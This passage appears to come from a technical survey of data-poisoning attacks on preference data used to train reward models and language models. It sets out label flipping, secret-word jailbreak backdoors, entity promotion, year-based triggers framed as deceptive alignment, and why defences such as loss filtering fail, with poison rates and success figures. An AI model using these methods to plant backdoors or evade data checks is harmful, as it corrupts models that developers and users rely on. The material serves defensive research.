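This dataset has a limited range of prompts, so some test prompts may closely resemble training prompts. But RankPoison also worked on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where 69.1% of answers became longer, compared with 42.7% after random flips. On LLaMA-13B the figures were 73.7% and 64.9%. Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% of labels to favour responses with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the language model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

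The linear calculation helps explain why RankPoison had more effect than random flips in the same direction. A flip changes the length weight in proportion to the difference in length between the two responses, and RankPoison picks pairs with large differences. RankPoison also avoided comparisons with a clear difference in safety, which limited the side effects. When Wang and colleagues dropped that restriction, 82.4% of answers were longer than the clean model's, but 16.7% were harmful.

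At a 1% poison rate, neither method made most answers longer. RankPoison needed at least 3%, ten times the rate at which promoting a single response succeeded. The two measures differ, but the linear calculation predicts such a gap, because far more clean comparisons constrain the length weight than constrain features specific to one response.

A stronger preference in the reward model did not always produce a stronger effect in the language model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for one, two or three passes through the data. The one-pass model favoured longer responses most often but led to the shortest answers after PPO. They also found that longer PPO training produced longer answers, so testing only the reward model can give a wrong estimate of the eventual damage.

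### Defences that failed

Wu and colleagues tested four defences from earlier work on classifiers:

- Spectral outlier detection removes comparisons whose features look statistically unusual.
- Meta-Sift tries to identify a clean subset of the data.
- Loss filtering trains a model, removes the comparisons with the highest loss and trains again.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically.

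None of the defenses that could be run on the language model had much effect, even though the poison rate was only 0.3%. Meta-Sift required too much computation to try there. On the other tasks, ALIBI was usually the most effective. With 10% of the labels flipped on the review data, it reduced the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion to about 40%. It also helped on Hopper and Walker but not on Reacher. Loss filtering usually matched ALIBI on Atari, but it had little effect on the reviews or, in most cases, on the robot tasks. Spectral detection was generally ineffective.

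Spectral detection is less effective against label flips because the text of every comparison is genuine. Loss filtering fails if the model has learned the false labels well. In the example with ten flipped comparisons, each has a margin of 3.43 and a loss of 0.03 after training. The honest comparisons on other prompts have a margin of 2.13 and a loss of 0.11, so the filter would remove the honest ones first.

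Wang and colleagues tried loss filtering against RankPoison by removing the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter evidently removed some comparisons that help train the model to be safe.

Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the labelling among more annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison. Only 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 question–answer pairs in the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. A single annotator with an average workload would handle 1.4%, almost five times the poison rate that was enough to promote one response. But that annotator could flip only the comparisons they were assigned, whereas the attacker in the language-model experiment could choose from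 the whole dataset.

### Later work on the number of flips

These experiments show that particular numbers of flips are enough, but they don't establish the minimum. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flips that can steer a reward model to a state the attacker specifies. It formulates this as a convex or linear programming problem and uses the solution to reduce the number of flips that existing attacks need.

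For a linear reward model, linear programming fits because each flip adds its difference vector z to the gradient. For the attacker's chosen weights w* to minimise the poisoned loss, the gradient there must be zero, so the flips must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} z_i=-\nabla L(w^*),$$

where L is the loss on the clean data. If the attacker could flip fractions of a label, finding the cheapest set would be a linear program.

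An attacker who injects comparisons can add difference vectors that the dataset doesn't already contain. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many synthetic comparisons such an attacker needs to make a model adopt a chosen policy, whether the model is trained with a reward model or with DPO. Fu, Sharma and colleagues ran broader experiments in *POISONBENCH*, testing 22 language models in eight scenarios.

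Defences designed specifically for preference data have begun to appear as well. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tests one for DPO on the Reddit dataset SHP, then varies the number of flips on three datasets. It also studies what happens when the developer misjudges how many labels the attacker can flip, which matters because a developer will rarely know this number.

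## Triggers, named entities and topics: how far a planted preference reaches

When Wu and colleagues promoted a chosen response, some of the flipped comparisons probably contained it. A trigger avoids this overlap between the poisoned data and the test. If an attacker ties a preference to a secret word, a researcher can add the word to prompts the attacker never touched and count how many preferences change. Researchers have run similar tests with named entities and single topics.

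### The same trigger on new prompts

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would make a language model comply with any harmful request. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two replies. In a random share of these, they added the trigger, a secret word, to the end of the prompt and swapped the label so that the more harmful reply was marked as preferred. This goes further than a label flip because it also changes the prompt, but the attacker writes neither reply. Rando and Tramèr trained reward models based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and tested them on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, with and without the trigger in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the less harmful reply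 scored higher.

| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) was enough to push accuracy on triggered prompts below chance. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed at any poison rate. The lowest accuracies on triggered prompts were close to the minimum possible for this kind of attack. If the trigger reversed every preference of a model that orders 74% of pairs correctly, the model would get 26% right. The 7B model got 27.2% right at a 10% poison rate.

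So few comparisons were probably enough because no clean comparison contained the secret word, so no correct label counteracted the learned interaction between trigger and response. Rando and Tramèr found similar trends with six other triggers, one of them a single token long. Poisoning only the pairs whose replies differed most in harmfulness strengthened the attack at a poisoning rate of 3%, where accuracy fell to 29.0% instead of 38.2%, but not at 0.5% or 1%.

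### Why the trained language model resisted

Planting the trigger in the language model was much harder than planting it in the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained language models with PPO on the scores of the poisoned 7B reward models and had them answer 224 held-out prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model then scored the answers. For both sizes of language model, the trigger worked only when the poison rate reached 5%, ten times the rate that pushed the reward models below chance. The reward model's rankings were almost as corrupted at 4% as at 5% (30.4% and 28.2% correct), so something other than those rankings must explain why the attack failed at 4%.

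This is partly because the language model writes its own responses during PPO, and the attacker can neither choose nor label them. A harmful response earns a high reward only if the model happens to write one after a triggered prompt. Raising the poison rate makes the attack more likely to work, because PPO then includes more triggered prompts and the reward model scores harmful responses to them higher. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF generally tolerates bad labels, since honest annotators often disagree. When they ran PPO for two passes instead of one, the attack worked at a 3% poison rate, though the effect was weaker than at 5%.

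They also assume that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during reinforcement learning, and the attack would presumably be even harder.

Rando and Tramèr also trained language models to imitate the preferred responses in the same poisoned data, without a reward model. Even at poison rates of 5% and 10%, these models did not acquire a trigger that worked on unseen prompts. Rando and Tramèr attribute the full attack's wider reach to PPO. The reward model seems at least as likely an explanation, because its preferences on unseen prompts had reversed before PPO began.

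### A trigger that honest comparisons also contain

Wang and colleagues tested a version of RankPoison with a trigger that required no change to the text. They chose a common question word and flipped labels towards the longer response only where the prompt contained it. They flipped 5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. Less than a quarter of the dataset contained the word, so they must have flipped more than a fifth of the comparisons that did.

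The planted preference for longer responses appeared almost entirely on triggered prompts. The share of pairs in which the reward model scored the longer response higher rose from 32.9% to 64.8% on triggered prompts, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% on other prompts. The model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on triggered prompts and did not fall on others.

The language model was less selective than the reward model. After PPO, 70.15% of its answers to triggered prompts were longer than the clean model's, but so were 54.37% of its answers to other prompts. The average answer grew from 65 to 81 tokens with the trigger and from 62 to 71 without it. Since the poisoning had barely changed how the reward model scored length on ordinary prompts, the nine extra tokens probably came from PPO itself. Like the reward model, a language model uses the same parameters for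 every prompt, so training it to answer one kind of question at length can lengthen its other answers. Some of the increase may be chance variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues chose the flips at random from the eligible triggered comparisons, answers to ordinary prompts became one token shorter.

### Named entities

Some attacks need no trigger because the planted preference concerns only the response. Baumgärtner and colleagues rewarded replies that mention a chosen entity in a chosen tone, and a reply to almost any prompt can do that.

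The attack injected three kinds of comparisons. On HH-RLHF, half of the injected comparisons ranked the attacker's reply above the reply that annotators had rejected. A quarter ranked it above a contrast reply, which mentions the same entity in the opposite tone. The remaining quarter ranked the originally rejected reply above the contrast reply. None compared the attacker's reply with the one annotators had preferred, yet the poisoned reward models scored the attacker's reply higher in nearly nine out of ten such pairs.

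Held-out contrast replies can show whether the reward model learned to favour the name alone. The table averages over six entities and two tones.

| Held-out test | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's reply above the contrast reply | 49.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| Originally rejected reply above the contrast reply | 42.3% | 61.1% | 20.1% | 53.9% |
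| Originally preferred reply above the contrast reply | 77.8% | 78.7% | 35.3% | 70.9% |

The reward models clearly distinguished the two tones, though maybe not completely, so the poison had not just raised the score of every mention of an entity. On SHP, the share of pairs in which the rejected reply beat the contrast reply rose from 20.8% to 70.4% when the attacker wanted a negative tone, but only from 19.4% to 37.4% when the attacker wanted a positive one. Perhaps some of the reward for praising an entity also went to replies that criticised it.

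Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share of the language model's answers with the wanted mention keeps rising over three rounds of best-of-N training and ends at 10% or more. Of their 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. When the attacker wanted positive mentions, the language model produced them on at least 95% of test prompts for all six entities on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP, even when the entity was irrelevant to the prompt. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

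The poison could reach the language model through the reward model or through supervised fine-tuning, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also added the attacker's replies to the fine-tuning data. To separate the two routes, they used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned language model's responses. In the early rounds it selected few that mentioned the entity, although such responses were available and the poisoned reward model favoured them. It selected them often only when most of the candidates contained the entity. They therefore recommend that developers use a trusted source for reward-model data, or at least a different source from the fine-tuning data. They did not train a language model on the clean reward model's selections, so the experiment shows what one round of selection would do but not the eventual result.

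They also estimate what an attacker would need with access to only one of the two datasets. If the attacker can poison only the reward model, the language model probably has to already mention the entity in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its responses. This resembles the obstacle Rando and Tramèr met. If the attacker can poison only the fine-tuning data, the reward model has to score the attacker's reply above the originally preferred one more than 82.8% of the time. Both figures come from comparing the 24 attacks after the fact, and one attack reached 11.2% with a reward model that scored the attacker's reply higher only 71.4% of the time.

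### From one topic to others

An attacker who poisons comparisons on one topic may also affect others. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a training service that secretly flips labels in a customer's data. They collected 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to a classifier, and flipped the labels on between 25% and 100% of that quarter. They then trained two small reward models on the altered data, based on DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured their accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set.

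| Share of on-topic labels flipped | Share of all labels flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

These figures combine pairs on the topic with pairs on other topics, and the drop is small enough that it could have come entirely from pairs on the topic. If a quarter of the test pairs were on the topic and the DistilBERT model reversed its preferences on exactly those, overall accuracy would fall by 7.9 points, which is more than the observed drop of 6.7 points.

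Entezami and Naseh also report that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores to a separate set of texts, many of them hateful, and conclude that these models encourage such content. But only differences between scores from the same model are meaningful, so higher scores from separately trained models are weak evidence for this on their own.

Rando and Tramèr provide better evidence on topics. In one experiment they added their trigger only to prompts about murder, then tested the reward model on the same triggered test set as before, which covers many kinds of harm. At a poison rate of 1%, accuracy fell to 36.3%, compared with 42.3% when they poisoned comparisons at random, and at 3% it fell to 30.2%. At both rates, poisoning only comparisons about murder made the reward model prefer the wrong response in most of the test comparisons.

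The trigger's effect spread less widely in the language model than in the reward model. After PPO, a 3% poison rate on murder alone was enough to make the trigger work on related prompts, but it had limited effect on other harmful topics. This is probably because every triggered prompt in PPO was about murder, so the language model never received a reward for harmful answers to triggered prompts on other topics. Testing only the final language model would therefore have missed most of the spread in the reward model.

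### Inside a poisoned reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines one of the poisoned models that Rando and Tramèr released, the 7B reward model with the 10% poison rate. Without the trigger, the model ordered 73.9% of 2,312 harmlessness pairs correctly. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of those correct preferences, which confirms Rando and Tramèr's original result.

The trigger that Rando and Tramèr had planted with comparisons about harm also reversed preferences about facts. The paper tests this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that check whether a model repeats false claims. Each pair consisted of a true answer and a false one written by a language model. The trigger reversed 96.9% of the pairs that the reward model had initially ordered correctly. For comparison, rewording the answers step by step to fool the same model reversed 27.7%, and adding misleading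 warnings and endorsements to them reversed 23.9%.

The linear model offers an explanation. Swapping the labels of randomly chosen comparisons reverses the preference for everything annotators liked about the preferred replies, including any qualities unrelated to harm. The reward model can fit these poisoned comparisons by giving every response feature an interaction with the trigger equal to −2 times the feature's ordinary weight. The trigger then reverses every margin, whatever the subject.

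The researchers looked for this effect inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 16,384 features and was applied to the activations at the twelfth layer. A small classifier distinguished triggered harmlessness pairs from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy when it used the differences between the features of the two responses in a pair. Its accuracy was 54.3% when it used the raw activations, little better than guessing.

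Suppressing the 200 features that became most active under the perturbation restored the correct order in 95.1% of the reversed harmlessness pairs and 95.5% of the reversed TruthfulQA pairs. About 95% of the untriggered pairs that had been correct stayed correct. Subtracting the average difference in raw activations repaired at most 2% of the reversed pairs. The reversal therefore seems to depend on only about 1.2% of the features, even though it affects preferences on very different subjects.

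The method's drawback as a defence is that the researchers chose the 200 features using examples that contained the trigger, which a developer would not normally know. Selecting the features on harmlessness pairs and suppressing them on factual ones would be a stricter test of whether the same features carry the effect everywhere.

### Triggers that never appeared in the poison

Fu and colleagues tested whether a planted behaviour extends to new triggers. They added a line giving the current year to every prompt. In the 97% of comparisons that were clean, the year was 2022 or 2023. In the other 3%, it was 2024 or 2025, and the worse response was labelled as preferred. They trained language models on these comparisons with DPO and tested them on years that did not appear in training. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the table averages the scores over each pair of years.

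| Model and quality graded | 2020–21, unseen | 2022–23, clean | 2024–25, poisoned | 2026–27, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, helpfulness | 63.0 | 63.1 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, helpfulness | 62.7 | 63.0 | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, truthfulness | 71.1 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, truthfulness | 71.5 | 71.0 | 66.9 | 68.2 |

The models treated unseen earlier years like the clean ones and unseen later years like the poisoned ones. Llama's truthfulness fell further on the unseen later years than on the poisoned years. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the years with version numbers. Qwen's helpfulness fell from 62.5 on the clean versions to 36.8 on the poisoned ones and 37.0 on later versions it had never seen. The effect on Llama was somewhat weaker for the unseen versions, where it scored 56.1, compared with 52.0 on the poisoned ones.

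Searching the training data for the exact trigger would therefore not reveal every input that activates the behaviour. But years and version numbers have a natural order that a model can easily extend, unlike a secret word, which has no obvious next value.

The poisoned labels in Fu and colleagues' experiment directly rewarded worse answers for later years, so the result shows that models can extend a planted condition. Fu and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently after release. That seems too strong, because the experiment does not show that models would develop such a condition without poisoned labels.

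### How the effect grows with the poison rate

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% in attacks that made language models mention a chosen name when the prompt contained a trigger. They report that the logarithm of the frequency f of such mentions rises in a straight line with the poison rate r:

$$\ln f = a\,r+b .$$

For Qwen-1.5-14B and the name Trump, a is 182.42 and b is −5.82, with an R² of 0.98. According to this equation, the model mentions Trump in 0.3% of answers with no poison, 1.8% at a poison rate of 1% and 71% at 3%. At 5% the equation gives about 2,700%, so it must stop holding well before that rate.

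At low rates, the first-order calculation predicts that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions changes linearly with the number of poisoned comparisons. In this calculation, margins change in proportion to that number. DPO's scores are logarithms of probability ratios, so as long as mentions are rare, the logarithm of their frequency changes in proportion to the change in the margin.

The researchers' equation predicts that a poisoning rate of 0.1% would raise mentions of Trump only from 0.30% to 0.36%. This suggests that very small amounts of poison would not substantially alter a model's behaviour, although the researchers conclude that even a minimal amount can.

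Rando and Tramèr's reward models followed a very different curve, with most of the damage occurring at the first 0.5%. Much of the difference is probably due to the different measures used. A reward model's ranking of two responses changes as soon as their margin crosses zero, whereas a language model mentions a name only when that answer becomes more probable than all the others it could write.

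### Which evidence applies to reward models

All of Fu and colleagues' main results, including the extrapolated triggers and the relation with the poison rate, come from models trained with DPO. Razin and colleagues showed, in a test with paraphrased responses, that such models can generalise differently from reward models. A reward model might still extend a planted trigger from 2025 to 2027, but showing this would require an experiment on a reward model.

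DPO also removes the obstacle that protected language models trained with PPO, because it directly raises the probability of the attacker's preferred response relative to the other one, whether or not the language model would have written it. The same number of poisoned comparisons should therefore affect a DPO-trained model more easily. According to Entezami and Naseh, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's design to DPO, with a trigger at the end of the prompt and a flipped label, and also tested random flips without a trigger. The attacks by Rando and Tramèr and by Fu and colleagues differ too much in data, models and aims to compare PPO and DPO fairly by their poison rates.

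Among training methods that don't use a reward model, the choice of loss function made only a moderate difference. Fu and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B under five such methods and measured how far a trigger lowered its grades for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average drop was 30.0 points for DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 for three others, including rDPO, which was designed to handle noisy labels. IPO did best, with a drop of 22.7, which they think is partly because it overfits less.

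The choice of trigger mattered far more in these experiments than in Rando and Tramèr's. With Tesla as the name to mention, a short question that fits naturally after most prompts raised mentions by 5.6 points on Llama-3-8B, while a word that looks out of place raised them by 96.6 points. An everyday polite word had little effect on either of the two models tested. This may be partly because ordinary words also occur in clean comparisons, which counteract the planted interaction.

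On prompts without the trigger, the frequency of mentions usually changed by less than two percentage points, but poisoning Llama-2-13B with Starbucks as the target changed it by 16 points. On triggered prompts, the attack could also damage qualities it did not target. GPT-4o-mini judged the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses 58% of the time. After four different attacks, the figure was between 26% and 51%. Part of that loss may simply come from forcing an irrelevant name into an answer.

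### Poison from ordinary users

In most of these experiments, the attacker works as an annotator or can edit the dataset. Some developers also collect preferences from their chatbots' users, which lets many more people submit poisoned comparisons. Rando and Tramèr warn that checking preference data could become harder if developers automatically add feedback from millions of untrusted users.

As Entezami and Naseh summarise it, the attackers in Chen and colleagues' *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024) are regular users who can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. They put trigger words in their prompts to influence the preference data the company collects from these conversations and, through that data, the reward model it trains for everyone.

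Since Reddit votes determine the labels in SHP, someone could in principle change a label by voting, without any access to the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected finished comparisons into SHP instead of casting votes, so their results do not show how many votes an attacker would need.

How many users an attack requires depends on whether the number of poisoned comparisons or their share of the data matters. If only the share matters, the 0.5% that reversed most of the reward model's preferences would mean 5,000 comparisons in a dataset of a million. But in the linear model, clean comparisons without the trigger do not dilute the attack, so about 200 triggered comparisons could be enough in a dataset of any size, provided the developer does not increase the penalty on large weights as the dataset grows.

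Rando and Tramèr argue that for PPO the share of triggered prompts matters more than their number, because two passes at a 3% poison rate had less effect than one pass at 5%. But they did not vary the size of their dataset, and the second pass repeated the same triggered prompts. New ones might have had more effect.

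## How model capacity changes the spread

"Capacity" can mean parameter count, effective dimension or the quality of a learned representation. Parameter count is how many numbers training can adjust. Effective dimension is roughly how many independent patterns of scores the model can fit to its training comparisons, given any penalty on large weights. A good representation has features that capture what responses have in common beyond their wording. Larger models often differ from smaller ones in all three respects, so researchers can't determine which one changed the spread by comparing model sizes alone.

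If a reward model's only feature is length, flipping the preference label on two responses of different lengths changes the margin of every other pair that differs in length. A flip has no effect on other prompts if each response has a score set by its own separate parameter. Neural reward models lie between these extremes.

### Leverage and effective dimension

Statisticians measure how strongly a model's prediction for a training example depends on that example's own label, and call this its leverage. For comparison i in a linear reward model, the leverage is

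$$h_i=\sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\;z_i^{\top}H^{-1}z_i .$$

The factor zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ estimates how much flipping a comparison's label lowers that comparison's own margin. Multiplying by σ(mᵢ)σ(−mᵢ) converts this drop into a change in probability, so a leverage of 0.01 means that a flip lowers the predicted probability of the original label by about one percentage point.

Without a penalty, the leverages of all n comparisons add up to the number of features d:

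$$\sum_i h_i=\operatorname{tr}\Big(H^{-1}\sum_i \sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}\Big)=\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}H)=d .$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average leverage is therefore d/n, which is 0.01 for a model with 100 features and 10,000 comparisons.

Suppose those 10,000 comparisons fall into equal groups, each with its own feature, and the labels in every group are evenly split. One flip then has these effects:

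| Number of features | Comparisons sharing each feature | Leverage | Drop in each of their margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

The total drop is about 4 in every row. More features concentrate it on fewer comparisons.

High leverage lets a model fit a flip locally, without changing its other training margins much. In the linear calculation, the changes in those margins satisfy

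$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(m_j)\sigma(-m_j)\,(\Delta m_j)^2=\frac{h_i(1-h_i)}{\sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)} .$$

For a given margin mᵢ, the right-hand side is largest at a leverage of 1/2 and falls to zero at 1. At a leverage of 1, no other comparison constrains the direction the flip pushes in, so the model can change its prediction for the flipped comparison without changing its predictions for the others.

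A penalty λ on large weights lowers the total leverage. If μₖ is how strongly the data constrain direction k, the sum becomes

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\lambda},$$

which is the effective dimension. Imagine 100 directions, ten with μ = 100 and ninety with μ = 1. With λ = 1 the effective dimension is about 55, and with λ = 10 it is about 17, although the model has 100 weights in both cases.

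Once a reward model has more parameters than training comparisons, its parameter count is a poor guide to leverage. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters on 15,000 comparisons. In the linear approximation, a model's effective dimension is the sum of its comparisons' leverages, and each leverage is at most 1. Their model's effective dimension was therefore at most 15,000, and adding parameters would not raise that limit.

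### Memorising a flip does not always contain it

Even when a model has enough capacity to memorise every label, a flipped label can still affect its predictions on unseen pairs. The formula above covers only the flip's effect on the other training comparisons.

This example uses 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response, with evenly split labels and λ = 1. The model has a shared length feature, equal to 1 for the longer response in each pair. Adding a private feature for each comparison, equal to 6 in that comparison and 0 in all others, lets the model memorise that comparison's label. The table shows the effect of flipping one label against the longer response.

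| Private features | Margin of the flipped comparison | Drop in the margin of an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to −0.004 | 0.0040 |
| One for every comparison | 2.57 to −2.57 | 0.0069 |
| One for the flipped comparison only | 2.57 to −2.57 | 0.0006 |

When every comparison has a private feature, the model memorises the flipped label completely, yet the unseen pair's margin falls by more than it did without memorisation. The private features make the flip's push on the length weight about seven times weaker, but they also absorb the clean labels, which makes the clean comparisons' resistance to that push about twelve times weaker. The margins of the other training comparisons fall by only 0.002, so someone who checked only those would underestimate the spread.

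The effect of a flipped label stays mostly local only when its comparison is easier to memorise than the clean ones. This could happen if the prompt contains something rare that the model can represent, such as a trigger. Even if the flipped comparison has high leverage, it would still affect an unseen prompt with the same trigger, because that prompt's difference vector would share the rare feature.

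### What the features represent

Effective dimension roughly determines how many comparisons a flipped label affects, and the model's representation determines which ones. Suppose a small reward model learns separately for each of 100 topics, including surfing and Luxembourg, whether annotators like agreement, while a larger model has a single feature for agreement on any topic. Each topic has 100 comparisons with evenly split labels. Flipping one surfing label against agreement lowers the margin for agreement by 0.04 on the 100 surfing comparisons in the small model, and by 0.0004 on all 10,000 comparisons in the large one. Each flip changes the margins less in the large model, but the changes add up across topics. If an attacker flips 50 surfing labels against agreement, the margin for agreement on Luxembourg falls by 0.02 in the large model and stays the same in the small one.

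A larger model can spread poison further if its features are more abstract, even though it could also memorise more. A higher parameter count alone doesn't guarantee abstract features. When Razin and colleagues tested paraphrased responses, reward models with a scalar head and DPO models generalised in opposite ways.

Some evidence suggests that representations become more abstract as models get larger. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found in 2023 that the training passages that most influenced a small language model's output tended to share words with that output, while those that most influenced a large model's output more often shared its theme. The study used ordinary language models, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for reward models of different sizes.

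### Linear and neural reward models on the same data

Wu and colleagues compared two reward models in their product-review experiment. Both took as input the numbers that BERT, a small language model, produces to represent each review. One computed a weighted sum of these numbers, and the other passed them through a three-layer neural network.

The network correctly ordered all of its training comparisons and 92.3% of the test comparisons, while the linear model correctly ordered 92.3% and 91.5%, respectively. Label-flipping attacks reached 100% success against the network at a 5% poison rate, but against the linear model only at 10%. The network was considerably more vulnerable, although it was less than one percentage point more accurate on test data.

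However, flipping comparisons close to the target worked best on the network, while the gradient-based method worked somewhat better on the linear model. Comparing the best attack on each model is a reasonable way to measure practical vulnerability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. The targets may also have differed, because Wu and colleagues choose them using a clean reward model's scores.

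The result also doesn't show that poison spread further in the network. The target was a review from the dataset, so the attacker may have flipped comparisons that contained it. The network's perfect training accuracy suggests that it could fit such flips individually, which would raise the target's score even if nothing spread. The linear model may have been harder to poison because many clean comparisons constrained the same weights. Testing both models on targets from outside the training data would distinguish spread from the fitting of individual flips.

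### Reward models of different sizes

Experiments on language-model reward models cover a narrow range of sizes. Rando and Tramèr tested reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and found no clear sign that size protects against their trigger, but they say confirming this would take experiments with larger models. Wang and colleagues, who flipped labels to favor longer answers, also lacked the resources to train models with more than 13 billion parameters.

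Baumgärtner and colleagues repeated their named-entity attack with a smaller reward model of about 330 million parameters. It learned the planted preference less precisely than the larger model did. They suggest that having fewer parameters may act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. But a smaller pretrained model usually represents text less well, and that could also make it worse at distinguishing praise of an entity from criticism.

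### Larger language models without a reward model

Most evidence on size comes from models that learn directly from responses or comparisons. Fu and colleagues trained 22 language models with DPO, all at the same poison rates. The table covers the six model series they tested at more than one size. It averages over four planted names and over four qualities, such as helpfulness, that the attacks were meant to lower on triggered prompts.

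| Series | Parameters (billions) | Increase in mentions (points) | Drop in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that model size has a mixed effect, and the results for planted names support this. The attack became much stronger with size in both Qwen series and much weaker in Llama-2. But the drop in quality grew with size in all six series, possibly because larger models give better answers without poison and so have more quality to lose.

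Averages over all 22 models suggest a clearer trend. The average increase in mentions was 17 points for the eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, 27 for the ten with roughly 7 billion and 57 for the four with 12 billion or more. However, three of those last four are Qwen models, so the last average may reflect the model family as much as size. The same attacks also had very different effects on models of similar size, raising mentions by 67 points in Llama-2-7B and by less than one in Yi-1.5-9B.

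Earlier experiments with instruction tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers, also gave conflicting results. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge texts containing a chosen phrase, and the error rate of a model with 3 billion parameters was more than double that of one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that the earlier paper's second attack, meant to make models produce useless output, was less effective on the 11-billion-parameter model than on the smaller ones.

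Bowen and colleagues then ran a larger test with 24 language models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, adopt a political bias, or write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. On average, larger models learned the bad behaviour faster, although the evidence was inconclusive for the insecure code triggered by the year. In the Gemma-2 series, larger models probably learned it more slowly.

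This experiment did not involve preference comparisons or label flips, and a model can learn faster from a few harmful examples without spreading their effect further. Still, the tests used requests and questions absent from the training examples, so a model that had only memorised the poison would have scored low.

### A fixed number or a fixed share of the data

Large models usually train on more data, so the effect of size also depends on whether clean data dilute the poison. In the linear calculation, clean comparisons dilute poison aimed at a feature they share, such as length, so an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. They do not dilute poison tied to a secret trigger, so a fixed number of poisoned comparisons should be enough however large the dataset is.

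Experiments with triggers in language models support the second prediction. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger that made the model write gibberish, but 100 were not. This held even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

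The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. The linear calculation predicts this because the added examples were harmless instructions without the trigger.

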